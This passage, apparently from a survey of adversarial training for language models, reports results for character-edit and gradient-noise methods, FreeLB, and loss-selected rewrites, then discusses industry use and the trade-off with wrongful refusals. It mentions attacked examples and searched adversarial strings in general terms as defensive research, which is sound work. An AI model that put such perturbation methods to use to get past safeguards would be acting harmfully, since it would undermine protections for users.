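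Misspelling a word can split it into different pieces, which moves the input much further than the noise does, so Cohen and colleagues used real edits for misspellings. They listed every version of a text with one character edit of a given type, scored each by the gradient, and trained on the highest-scoring version. This applies HotFlip's idea to models that take word pieces as input, though the score is probably rough because an extra piece shifts all the later tokens. On a word-relation task with one letter deleted, accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 60.8% for gradient noise alone, 61.2% for random noise and 60.7% for ordinary training. They did not include a control with randomly chosen character edits.

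Noise was less reliable for models that write answers. Cohen and colleagues tested FreeLB, an earlier gradient-noise method, on two question-answering tasks with 200 training examples each. It scored 57.0 on one, below ordinary training (58.9) and random noise (59.7), and 76.6 on the other, well above both (68.1 and 69.3). The best results, 59.8 and 80.8, came from a method that doesn't use gradients to choose words. GPT-5.2 wrote several altered versions of each example in advance, and the model trained on the one with the highest measured loss.

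### Use in deployed models

Howe and colleagues call adversarial training an industry-standard way to improve robustness and write that models usually go through safety training, including on attacked examples, before release. This doesn't show that developers use gradients to search for tokens, because attacked examples can also come from human testers or another language model, and Howe and colleagues don't say which products or methods they mean. They also think leading developers probably use other defences, such as separate models that screen requests and answers.

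The evidence for searched strings and embedding noise comes from open models that researchers trained themselves. The largest is *MixAT*'s Qwen model, with 32 billion weights. The classifier results may be the closest to practical use, since content filters are classifiers and their wrong refusals are easy to count. For a general chatbot, a developer would have to weigh the added protection against the harmless requests the model starts to refuse.
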